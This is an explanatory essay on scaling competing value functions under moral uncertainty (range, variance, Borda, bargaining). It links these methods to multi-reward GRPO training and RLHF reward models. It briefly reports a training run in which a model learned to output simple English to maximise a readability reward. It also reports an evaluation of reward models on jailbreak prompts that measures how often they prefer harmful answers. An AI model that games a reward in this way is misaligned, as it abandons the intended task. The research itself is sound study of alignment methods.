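A function with a smaller spread gets a larger scaling factor, so all three measures give the function with rare extremes two to five times as much weight per point as the function that sorts options into two equal classes. Range normalization gives them the same weight. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think this difference counts in favor of all three measures, but they have no clear intuition about which handles such cases best, so they use formal arguments to decide.

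### How much each option counts

A mean or a variance depends on how much each option counts. The calculation above counts all options equally, but in general the agent needs a *measure* over them, a set of shares that add up to one. The paper again takes these shares from the agent's prior probabilities. An unbounded function has no finite range, but its variance can be finite if the options far from the mean have small enough shares. Variance normalization can therefore handle some theories, such as total utilitarianism, that range normalization cannot.

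But the measure can also determine which option wins. Suppose A, B, D and E have equal shares and C's share varies. When C has a fifth of the total, it wins. Once its share passes about a quarter, V's relative weight drops below 0.1125 and A wins. So the agent rejects C because options like C are common, although C's scores on both functions haven't changed. This makes some sense for an agent that will face many decisions. If chances of a large gain on V arise often, V needs less weight per point to have the same influence overall. It makes less sense if C's share only reflects how someone wrote down the list.

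Fixing the measure in advance also causes problems when evidence changes the stakes. An agent with credence in both average and total utilitarianism might set its scales while expecting a small universe. If it then learns that the universe can hold vastly more people, the stakes on total utilitarianism become enormous relative to its scale, and that theory determines almost every decision. Recomputing the scales would prevent this, but the agent might then choose an option while knowing that its new scales would favor another once it had chosen.

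### Distance from indifference

The formal arguments start from *equal say*, the aim that functions with equal credence should have equal influence. A choice of scale can easily violate this, as average and total utilitarianism show. If the agent equates the two theories on worlds with only one person, real decisions matter far more on total utilitarianism because they affect a world of billions. Total utilitarianism then determines almost all of those decisions, even at a low credence. If the agent instead equates the theories on worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every decision.

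Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three things that equalizing theories' influence might do: describe how the theories really compare, correct real comparisons that would give some theory too much influence, or supply a common scale where no real comparison exists. They disagree about whether giving theories equal influence has any bearing on how the theories really compare.

Their first argument is that a function's influence might be measured by its distance from the nearest flat function, meaning one that gives every option the same value. A flat function has no effect on any choice, and shrinking a function's scale brings it closer to being flat. The five values of U are the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space, and the flat functions form a line in that space. The flat function nearest to U is 4.4 everywhere, at a distance of √89.2, or about 9.44. For V the nearest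 is 33.4 everywhere, at a distance of about 77.0. Making these distances equal gives V a relative weight of 9.44/77.0, or about 0.123, which is the same weight that equal variance gives.

The paper's appendix states that this distance equals the standard deviation, but its formula leaves out the division by n, so the distance is √n times the standard deviation. The error doesn't matter on a single menu, because the factor is the same for every function. It would matter to a broad version that averaged over menus of different sizes. Averaging distances would give a menu of twenty options twice the weight of a menu of five with the same standard deviation, whereas averaging standard deviations would weight them equally.

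The distance so far is the ordinary Euclidean one. Two other natural distances lead to different normalizations:

| Distance between two functions | U to flat | V to flat | V's relative weight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 9.44 | 77.0 | 0.123 | C |
| Sum of the differences (l1) | 18 | 105 | 0.171 | C |
| Largest single difference | 5 | 50 | 0.100 | A |

Under the l1 distance, the nearest flat function equals the median value, so the argument supports giving every value function the same deviation from the median. If distance is instead the largest difference between two functions, the nearest flat function is halfway between the best and worst values, at a distance of half the range, so the argument supports range normalization.

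The paper favors Euclidean distance because it alone in this family treats all directions in the space alike. That property is attractive in geometry, but its relevance here is doubtful, since rotating the space mixes the values of different options together and it is hard to see why an agent's scales should respect that operation. The paper concedes that this argument alone doesn't establish variance normalization. It excludes rules like Sen's and Sepielli's, which correspond to no natural distance, and leaves at least three candidates.

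### Voting power

The other argument is based on *voting power*, an idea from the theory of elections. A voter's voting power is the chance that their vote decides the result, if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord replace the vote with a tiny amount of extra credence.

Let S be the agent's credence-weighted sum of functions, and let T be a function that gains a small credence p. The new sum is (1 − p)S + pT. Suppose S ranks B above A by a gap of s, and T ranks A above B by a gap of t. The new sum reverses S's order if pt > (1 − p)s. When p is tiny, this means s is between zero and roughly pt. If the agent has no idea what S looks like, so that one small gap is about as likely as another, the chance of a reversal is proportional to t.

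The chance that T's extra credence decides the outcome, averaged over pairs of options, is therefore proportional to T's mean absolute difference. To give every function the same chance, we must give them all the same mean absolute difference. In the example, V's relative weight is then about 0.137, and C wins.

That version counts all reversals equally, however little is at stake. But for a utilitarian theory, deciding whether someone gets a pinprick matters much less than deciding whether a million people die. If each reversal instead counts in proportion to what it gains on T, the expected gain is proportional to t², because the chance of a reversal and the gain are each proportional to t. The average squared gap between two random options is twice the variance, so this version leads to variance normalization.

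This seems circular because measuring the gain on T already requires a scale for T. The paper therefore requires that gains be measured on the same scale the agent uses to choose. Doubling a function's scale then doubles both its chance of deciding the outcome and the size of the gain, so the expected gain quadruples. Only one scale for each function brings its expected gain to the common level.

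The authors prefer variance partly because both arguments lead to it, and the second version of the voting argument is more persuasive than the appeal to Euclidean distance. But the proof needs strong assumptions about ignorance. Relabeling the options must not change the probabilities of the forms S might take, and an option's chance of being on the menu must not depend on which other options are on it. An exact copy of an option breaks both conditions, because S always gives the copy and the original the same value, and the two will usually be available together.

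### Copies and irrelevant signals

Suppose the agent can do C in either of two ways, and the difference matters on neither function. The menu now has six entries, two of which are worth 1 on U and 100 on V. V's relative weight, and the option with the highest total, are as follows:

| Spread made equal | Five options | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.123 (C) | 0.101 (A) |
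| Mean difference | 0.137 (C) | 0.101 (A) |
| Median deviation | 0.171 (C) | 0.104 (A) |
| Range | 0.100 (A) | 0.100 (A) |

Range normalization chooses A whether C is listed once or twice. Every other method chooses C when it is listed once, but not when it is listed twice. C is an outlier in V, so a second copy raises V's standard deviation from 34.4 to 40.1, while U's falls slightly to 4.06. Under equal variance, C still wins if any one of the other four options is listed twice instead.

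One repair is to split C's share of the measure between the copies, which restores the weight of 0.123. This is easy for exact copies, but real options come in near-copies, such as leaving now or a minute from now, and someone has to decide whether these are one option or two. An agent with a principled measure already has an answer, unlike one that simply counts the entries on a list.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compared them on several such tests in the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. The options there are *policies*, complete plans that specify what the agent does after each thing it might observe. Another post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, defines the tests more finely and divides the one about irrelevant information in two. In the table, "mean-max" is the rule that equalizes the distance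 from the mean to the best option:

| Test | Range | Mean-max | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A function and its negative get the same scale | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copies of a policy change nothing | Yes | No | No | No |
| An irrelevant signal changes nothing, if it is all the agent will observe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It also changes nothing if the agent might observe something else instead | Yes | Yes | No | No |

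To see how irrelevant information can matter, suppose the agent will read its menu on either white or cream paper, with equal probability. A policy now lists one choice for white and one for cream, so there are 25 policies instead of five. Each policy is worth the average of its two choices. If all policies count equally, the variances of U and V both halve, so V's relative weight stays at 0.123. The mean difference, by contrast, falls by a quarter for a function that puts half the options at 0 and half at 1, but by only 9% for one that puts a tenth of them at 0 and the rest at 1.

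Equalizing variance fails when the agent might face another decision. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of getting the menu of A to E, and otherwise chooses between G and H, where G is better by 2 points on U and 30 on V. Over the ten possible policies, V's relative weight is about 0.116, so the agent picks C from the first menu. If the first menu can come on white or cream paper, there are fifty policies and V's relative weight is about 0.110, so the agent picks A, whichever paper it sees.

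As irrelevant detail increases, the first decision contributes less to the variance, until the scales depend almost entirely on G and H. Armstrong considers this a big worry. An agent using equal variance could not ignore the color of the ink in a proposal, or a slight reddening in a distant star's light, even if every candidate function is indifferent to it.

Range normalization passes every test, so Armstrong judged it formally the best method, despite having earlier called it the dumbest. But Armstrong saw no clear reason why the worst possible policy should affect the scale, and worried that this dependence might leave the agent open to extortion.

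The tests are also open to dispute. One commenter on the post with the definitions rejected the symmetry assumption, under which the names and internal details of policies make no difference. The commenter argued that policies have a structure that arbitrary relabeling destroys, and that nobody should be able to rig the weights by adding impossible outcomes to the model. Range normalization is very vulnerable to this kind of rigging. A commenter on the comparison argued that variance has a practical advantage because an agent can estimate it from a sample of policies. Finding the best and worst policies requires searching through all of them, which is often infeasible.

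All these normalizations give the same result when the value functions have equal credence and swapping them amounts to relabeling the options, as Armstrong notes elsewhere.

### Random policies and random dictators

Armstrong's favorite rule at the time was mean-max normalization, which Sepielli had mentioned as an alternative to equal ranges. The mean is the expected value of a random policy, and the maximum is the value of the best policy. An agent with only one value function tries to get from the mean to the maximum. The difference between them is also the most that an agent completely ignorant of its own function would give up, in that function's units, to learn what it was.

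If the menu in the example includes a copy of C, V's relative weight under mean-max rises from about 0.084 to 0.111. That is just short of the tipping point, so mean-max still chooses A.

One difficulty is defining "random." If an agent acts by typing the name of an option, random typing produces short names more often than long ones. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another to none, the first might count once or twenty times. A random policy also includes acts that no candidate function recommends.

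Armstrong later proposed replacing the random policy with a *random dictator*, a lottery that picks a value function with probability equal to its credence and does what that function ranks highest. The scale of a function is then one divided by

max u − (expected value of u under the random dictator).

Copies of C make no difference to this, because every copy is worth the same on both functions. The terrible option F from the last section makes no difference either, since no function ranks it first.

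In the example with equal credences, the lottery is a coin toss between A and C. It falls 4.5 short of U's maximum and 40 short of V's, so V's relative weight is 4.5/40, or 0.1125, and A and C tie. The rule can still favor a compromise that has no chance of winning the lottery. If the menu also included an option worth 9 on U and 90 on V, that option would fall short of the best by only 0.22 on U and 0.25 on V in the new units, while A falls short by 2 on V and C by 2 on U.

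The trouble starts when credences differ. Let p be the credence in U. The lottery falls short of U's maximum by 9(1 − p) and of V's by 80p. The weights are credence divided by shortfall, so V's relative weight is

0.1125 × ((1 − p)/p)².

A function's credence counts twice, because it raises both the function's weight and its scale. The scale is larger for a likely function because the lottery usually picks what is best by that function, which leaves it a small shortfall. If U has a credence of 90%, its nine-to-one advantage becomes 81 to one. Similar functions also raise each other's scales. If nine of ten equally likely functions roughly agree, the lottery nearly always picks something that scores well on those nine, so their scales grow on top of their advantage in numbers. Armstrong considered using the square root of the credence instead, but found that the obvious repairs make the result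 jump when a credence approaches zero or two functions become identical.

The scale also grows without limit as the shortfall shrinks. If the shortfall is zero, the options that the other functions rank first are all among the best on this one too, so the agent can consider only the options that are best on this function and use the others to choose among them. If the shortfall is tiny but not zero, tiny differences on this function can outweigh everything else.

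### Several rewards in the training of language models

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train on several rewards at once, such as scores for correctness, format and length. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and then normalize the sum.

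*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) normalizes each reward separately before adding them. This is narrow variance normalization, with the group of answers as the menu. If A to E are a group of five answers scored by U and V, adding the rewards before normalizing gives sums of 30, 34, 101, 22 and 2, with a mean of 37.8. A then gets a negative advantage even though it is the best answer on U. The advantages have a correlation of 0.99 with V and −0.17 with U. Normalizing first gives A a positive advantage, and the correlation is 0.60 with each of U and V.

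Ichihara and colleagues prove a more general result for uncorrelated rewards in large groups. If the rewards are summed before normalization, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. If each of the K rewards is normalized separately before summing, every correlation is 1/√K, so the rewards have equal influence in this sense.

They also trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. Under ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote only simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge model, not used in training, preferred the GRPO-trained model's output to the untrained model's in 35.6% of comparisons. It preferred the output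 of the model trained with separate normalization in 68.8%.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, uses the same formula for a different reason. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first answer fails both. If the second answer passes one, GRPO gives the two answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If it passes both, GRPO gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation of the sum removes the difference. Normalizing each reward separately gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in a training batch together, so that using more rewards does not make the updates larger.

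This argument is about the strength of the training signal, since both methods rank the two answers the same way. Another of the paper's examples is wrong. It has three answers that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and the paper states that GDPO gives them nonzero advantages. With equal weights, the two rewards cancel exactly after normalization, because each is the negative of the other.

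Liu and colleagues report gains over GRPO on most of their tests. On a tool-calling benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Another small model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 23.1% to 29.4%, with fewer overlong answers. With three rewards for coding, pass rates were about the same, but there were fewer bugs and overlong answers.

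*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposed the same normalization in the same month for models that classify images, and *AesCode* (2026) uses GDPO to combine seven rewards for code that produces visual designs. The evidence that the normalization helps is mixed. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO with GRPO on coding at four model sizes. Their average scores were nearly equal at the three smaller sizes, but at the largest GDPO averaged 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%.

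### Weights that change from prompt to prompt

GDPO computes its standard deviations within each group of answers, so it has the weaknesses of narrow normalization. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect multiplies each reward by its chosen weight divided by the reward's standard deviation on the current prompt. Because these effective weights vary between prompts, no single set of weights describes what the model is learning to maximize.

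Suppose a model writes four answers. A correctness reward scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a style reward scores them 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. If the two rewards are normalized separately and weighted equally, the first answer, which is correct, gets an advantage of −0.30, and the last, which is wrong, gets 0.30. Adding the raw rewards would instead give the first answer 1.70 and the last 0.73. The advantages would be the same if the style scores were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a style gap of 0.03 on one prompt counts as much as a gap of 0.6 on another.

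The effect is milder for pass-or-fail rewards. In a group of four, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.50 or 0.58 unless they are all equal. It varies more in larger groups. If one answer in a group of sixteen fails, the standard deviation is 0.25, so the reward has about twice the weight it has when half of them fail.

Dividing by a small spread causes trouble with a single reward too. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes training that gives longer answers slightly less reward. When all the answers to a prompt are correct, only tiny differences due to length remain, and the division makes these as large as a real difference between right and wrong. Its remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division also makes updates noisier on prompts where rewards vary little. But when Liu and colleagues left out the division in GRPO with two rewards,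 the model never learned the required format, and none of its answers on the tool-calling benchmark had it.

A broader normalization would compute each reward's standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts. Olaleye and colleagues tried this as a control with two rewards. The control reached an average training reward of 0.965, compared with 0.986 for GDPO, over three runs on one small model. This is weak evidence against the broader normalization, because the control also compared answers across prompts, which tends to give positive advantages to any answer to an easy prompt.

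Their main concern is with correlated rewards, because normalizing each reward separately counts what they share once for each reward. They therefore transform the rewards to remove the correlation before adding them. With three rewards, this gave 3.8% more training reward than GDPO but slightly lower accuracy on new prompts (0.438 against 0.446). The transformation can also make a reward's weight negative, so that training discourages what the reward was meant to encourage. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the smaller weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics test with nearly identical rewards for correctness and format, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. An agent with credences can handle near-duplicate value functions more simply, by dividing one credence between them.

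CorrGRPO keeps the plain weighted sum of the rewards instead of equalizing them, so their relative weights are the same on every prompt. It uses the correlations between rewards only to set the overall scale of the update. In the coding comparison, it had the best average score at all four sizes, with 51.5% at the largest.

Developers often don't want to give their rewards equal influence anyway. Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight on the length reward made little difference to how often a model's answers were too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked. With GDPO, this raised the larger DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four attempts at normalizing rewards separately, none of which beat a baseline that made the other rewards depend on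 correctness. Such a rule suits developers who already know that correctness matters most, but an agent with equal credence in U and V has no such ranking to use.

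## Counting ranks with the Borda rule

Equal range and equal variance both need value functions that measure how much better one option is than another, but some moral theories may only rank options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give Kant's ethics as a plausible example. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they think it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. For an agent whose candidate value functions all merely rank options, they recommend the Borda rule, a voting method that uses only ranks.

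An option's *Borda score* on a value function is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in the function, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. When there are no ties, giving one point for each option beaten leads to the same choice. With five options, first place is then worth 4 points and last place 0:

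| Option | Points on U | Points on V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 2 |

B wins under the Borda rule, as it does whenever the credence in U is between one third and two thirds. A won under range normalization and C won under variance normalization, but no weights on U and V would have made B win.

Subtracting the number of options that rank higher matters when there are ties. If a function ranks two of four options equally at the top and the other two equally at the bottom, counting only the options each one beats gives scores that total 4. The total for a strict ranking is 6. With the subtraction, the scores for every function total zero, with or without ties.

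### The case for Borda

One alternative is to follow the most probable theory. MacAskill and colleagues argue against this with the case of a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects an acquittal to set off a deadly riot. Ordering a retrial would lead to an acquittal later, with less risk of a riot. The judge has credence in three theories:

| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
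|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| Common sense | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Deontological | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

The most probable theory ranks a conviction first, and a conviction is also the option most likely to be best. But the judge is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and both other theories rank a conviction last. Under the Borda rule, a retrial wins with 1.34 points, against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction.

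*Condorcet methods* also choose the retrial. They compare options two at a time, weighting each theory by its credence, and pick the option that beats every other. If no option does, they need a further rule, such as picking the option whose worst defeat is smallest. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because extra credence in a theory can lead to an option that the theory ranks lower. Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet method has this defect. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, raising the credence in a theory from 1/16 to 1/4 moves the Condorcet choice from that theory's second-best option to its third-best. The same change moves the Borda choice from the theory's worst option to its second-best. Borda avoids the defect because extra credence in a theory only adds more of that theory's own scores.

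Other rules that give points by rank also avoid the defect, but only Borda satisfies Cancellation, the condition that all the options tie if, for every pair, the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. A cautious agent with 50% credence in the order X, Y, Z and 50% in the reverse might reject this condition and prefer Y, which is never worst. MacAskill and colleagues reply that agents should by default be neutral about risk when they have numerical values, and so should be neutral here. This reply is not very strong, because neutrality about risk concerns how an agent treats differences in value that it can measure. It doesn't imply that the step from first to second is as large as the step from second to third.

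### A lottery that beats B on both functions

B still scores lower on both value functions than the lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. To compare B with the lottery, the agent has to decide how to score lotteries, and neither obvious way works.

The agent could score a lottery by averaging the points of its outcomes. Every lottery over A and C then gets 5 points and B gets 6, so the agent ranks B above a lottery that has a higher expected value on both functions. This violates Harsanyi's ex ante Pareto condition. Alternatively, the agent could treat that lottery as a sixth option. The lottery then comes second on both functions and scores 8, while A, B and C score 6 each. This respects the Pareto condition but violates independence, which Harsanyi also requires, because the agent now ranks the lottery above both of its possible outcomes.

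A defender can answer that functions that only rank outcomes don't imply a shared preference for the lottery over B. If U only ranks A above B and B above C, we could write B's value as 9.5 instead of 9, and the lottery, worth 9.1 on U, would then be worse than B. Rankings are enough to compare some lotteries. For example, one lottery is better than another if, for every rank above the lowest, it gives a higher chance of an outcome at that rank or above. When all the functions favor the same lottery in this way, an agent that averages points will favor it too, because points rise with rank. The agent therefore satisfies as much of the Pareto condition as its functions can support.

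This answer does not apply to U and V as given, because their numbers carry information about lotteries. MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend the rule for such functions either. In their example, X is worth 10 on one theory and 0 on the other, Y 9 and 90, and Z 0 and 100. With equal credences, the Borda rule ranks all three equally, although Y is nearly the best option on both theories.

### Added options

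B wins only because the menu includes D and E, which nobody would choose. If the menu contains only A, B and C, each gets 2 points. D ranks between B and A on V, and E ranks between B and C on U, so adding them gives B a one-point lead over both A and C.

Adding options can also make B lose. Suppose we add two slightly worse versions of A, one worth 9.9 on U and 19 on V and the other worth 9.8 and 18. A now wins with 9 points, against 8 for B and 7 for C.

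MacAskill and colleagues propose a measure over the options, the same remedy as for copies under variance normalization. An option's score becomes the share of the options below it minus the share above it. If the three versions of A split the one-fifth share that A had before, B wins again, by 0.80 to 0.67. The measure also keeps scores finite when there are infinitely many options. But it doesn't help with D and E, because they are not versions of any other option.

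A broad version of the rule, which ranks all conceivable options, would remove this dependence on the menu. But an agent has no idea where its own options fall in that ranking, which is partly why MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, also doubts that anyone can define a principled measure over all possible options without absurd results.

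Tarsney's more basic complaint is that this sensitivity makes sense only if the number of options between two others roughly indicates a hidden difference in value. A defender who says it does can no longer answer the Pareto objection by denying that such differences exist. The number of options would also be a poor guide in the example. B is two places above C on U and two places above A on V, but the first gap covers 80% of U's range and the second only 5% of V's.

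### Mixing rankings and numbers

An agent may have credence in some value functions that give numbers and others that give only rankings. MacAskill and colleagues suggest turning each ranking into Borda scores and scaling these to the same variance as the numerical functions. If U keeps its numbers but V gives only a ranking, B gets 1.80, A 0.62 and C 0.61. C won when V's numbers were used, because its value under V was far above the others.

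Tarsney objects that this method invents information, since infinitely many sets of numbers fit any ranking. Equalizing the variance also lets hopeless options distort the result. Suppose ten theories rank a million options and agree on which hundred are worth considering. Nine of the theories rank the rest strictly, but the tenth treats them as tied. The tenth theory's scores vary far less, so equalizing the variance makes its scale about 58 times as large as the others'. If it has 1% credence and the others have 11% each, it has about five times as much influence as any one of them on the choice among the good options. The other nine can still outweigh it if they agree, so Tarsney goes too far in concluding that the tenth theory's favorite is certain to win, but the imbalance is still a serious problem.

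Tarsney tentatively prefers a procedure with two stages. The agent first combines the theories that supply the same kind of information, using the best rule for that kind. It then combines the results with each other, using only what every theory supplies, such as a ranking or a verdict on which options are permissible. MacAskill had already found a problem with procedures of this sort:

| Theory | Credence | X | Y | Z |
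|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 4/9 | First | Second | Third |
| Numerical, first theory | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Numerical, second theory | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose the two numerical theories share a scale. Together they favor Z with a combined credence of 5/9, so Z wins. If the agent then drops the first numerical theory, the remaining credences become 4/7 and 3/7, and X wins. X has gained because the agent lost confidence in a theory that ranked X first, which is the same kind of defect that counted against Condorcet methods.

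Tarsney replies that the variance method has this defect as well. Suppose two theories share a scale and both favor X over Y, but on one of them Z is catastrophic. Scaling the pair to a standard variance shrinks the difference between X and Y on both theories, so a third theory that favors Y can make Y win. If the agent drops the theory on which Z is catastrophic, the other theory in the pair regains its influence and X can win. So this defect gives no reason to prefer the variance method to Tarsney's.

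### Reward learning as a Borda count

Developers of language models often use the Borda rule without deliberately choosing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function to the choices, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Developers usually fit the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that everyone shares a single reward function r and that a person picks answer a over answer c with probability σ(r(a) − r(c)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

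People disagree, and the reward function has no input for who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count.

Suppose people compare every pair equally often and there is unlimited data. Let p(a, c) be the share of comparisons between a and c that a wins. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. At that point the derivative with respect to each r(a) is zero, which gives

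Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every c other than a. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, counting one contest against each other answer. The right side is the number it actually gets, which is its Borda count. Now suppose r(a) is greater than r(b). The model then predicts that a does better than b against every third answer, and that a beats b more than half the time. So a has more predicted wins than b, and since predicted and actual wins are equal, a also has the higher Borda count.

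If half the people judge by U and half by V, and everyone picks the answer they rank higher, the fitted rewards are about 1.96 for B, 1.46 for A and C, and 0 for D and E. Training on these rewards pushes the model towards always giving B. But both groups would do better on average if it gave A 90% of the time and C 10%.

The ranking can also differ from the one by average utility, even when majorities agree with the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options:

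| Option | Worth to people | Average | Wins against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6.0 | 60%, 60% |
| Y | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 40%, 90% |
| Z | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 40%, 10% |

X has the highest average and beats each of the others, but the reward model ranks Y first because Y's average win rate is 65% and X's is 60%. Y's rate is higher because it beats Z more often than X does, though Y is only slightly better than Z.

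No other way of fitting such data solves the problem in general. Suppose half the people prefer Y to X by 3 points and half prefer X to Y by 1. Y is better on average, but the comparisons split evenly. If the margins are swapped, X is better on average, and the comparisons still split evenly. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average value when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. That assumption fails when a few people care intensely about one option.

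Borda elections also reward voters for misreporting their rankings. MacAskill and colleagues set this objection aside because moral theories cannot lie, but it does apply when the rankings come from people who label training data.

### Tests on simulated and real comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number. An option at 0.8 or above was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. Average utility therefore rises steadily with the number, but the Borda count drops from about 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, because options from there up lose to everything below 0.8 half the time. The learned reward followed the Borda count rather than average utility.

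They then used a public Anthropic dataset in which people had compared a chatbot's answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. Because the prompts revealed which standard applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

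| Training labels | Reward used | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Single number | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Single number | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Distribution, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Distribution, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from the proposed remedy, which learns a range of possible rewards for each answer. Scoring each answer by the average of its range did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary reward. Scoring it by the bottom of the range did better, because that penalizes answers on which the two standards disagree. The experiment supports the remedy more than the theorem, since almost any way of mixing the two standards would put the combined model between the other two. It also tested only the reward models, without training a chatbot on them.

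### How much utility the ranking can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far training on comparisons can fall short of the best average utility. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility available to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the user picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more reliably users pick the answer they prefer. Because this setup already puts all users on one scale, it measures the utility lost by training on comparisons but doesn't help choose the scale.

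The noise in people's choices turns out to be useful. If everyone always picked the answer they preferred, the Borda rule's distortion would be infinite, because nothing would distinguish a mild preference from a strong one. With noise, people with mild preferences sometimes pick the other answer, so win rates reveal something about strength. But σ flattens out, so a strong preference still counts for too little. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

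(β/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ),

which is about 2.53 when β is 5. The Borda rule, and therefore RLHF, always has a worse guarantee than this, but never worse than its square, or about 6.4 when β is 5.

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the minimum. It looks for a policy, possibly a randomized one, that wins at least half its comparisons on average against any other policy. This doesn't always narrow the choice much. When half the people judge by U and half by V, the options A, B and C all tie, so any of them or any mixture of them qualifies.

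RLHF does much worse once developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, as they normally do. Suppose users mostly compare X and Y with a popular answer Z, which the original model almost never gives. The rewards for X and Y then mostly reflect how often each beats Z. A tiny minority that loves Y can raise Y's reward above X's, even though X has higher average utility. Since training can't make Z common enough to matter, it puts almost all the probability on Y. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with β in such cases, and without limit if the choice of which answers to compare is correlated. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee.

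The results also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. For large β, the top model's average utility to its users could be lower than another model's by a factor of about β. Gölz and colleagues constructed these worst cases and did not measure the distortion of any actual leaderboard or trained model. Average utility can also hide a large loss to a small group, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion at the group level.

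## Weights that come out of bargaining

Range and variance normalization first fix the scale of each value function and then find the option with the highest total. Bargaining theory instead selects a compromise first, based on how much each side gains from it, and then derives the weights from that compromise. The bargaining is a metaphor when the sides are value functions, but the mathematics requires only each function's preferences over lotteries.

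A *bargaining problem* has two parts. One is the set of feasible outcomes, described by their values on each function. If the agent can choose lotteries, the set also contains every mixture of its members. The other part is the *disagreement point* d, the outcome that the bargainers get if they reach no agreement. A function's gain from x is gᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) − dᵢ. John Nash proposed in 1950 that, among the outcomes on which nobody loses, the bargainers should choose the one with the largest product of gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this to an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right, and use its credences as exponents:

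g₁(x)^p₁ · g₂(x)^p₂ · … · gₖ(x)^pₖ.

If the agent lists the same theory twice, with credences of 0.2 and 0.3, the two factors multiply to give the gain to the power 0.5, the same factor as if the theory were listed once with a credence of 0.5.

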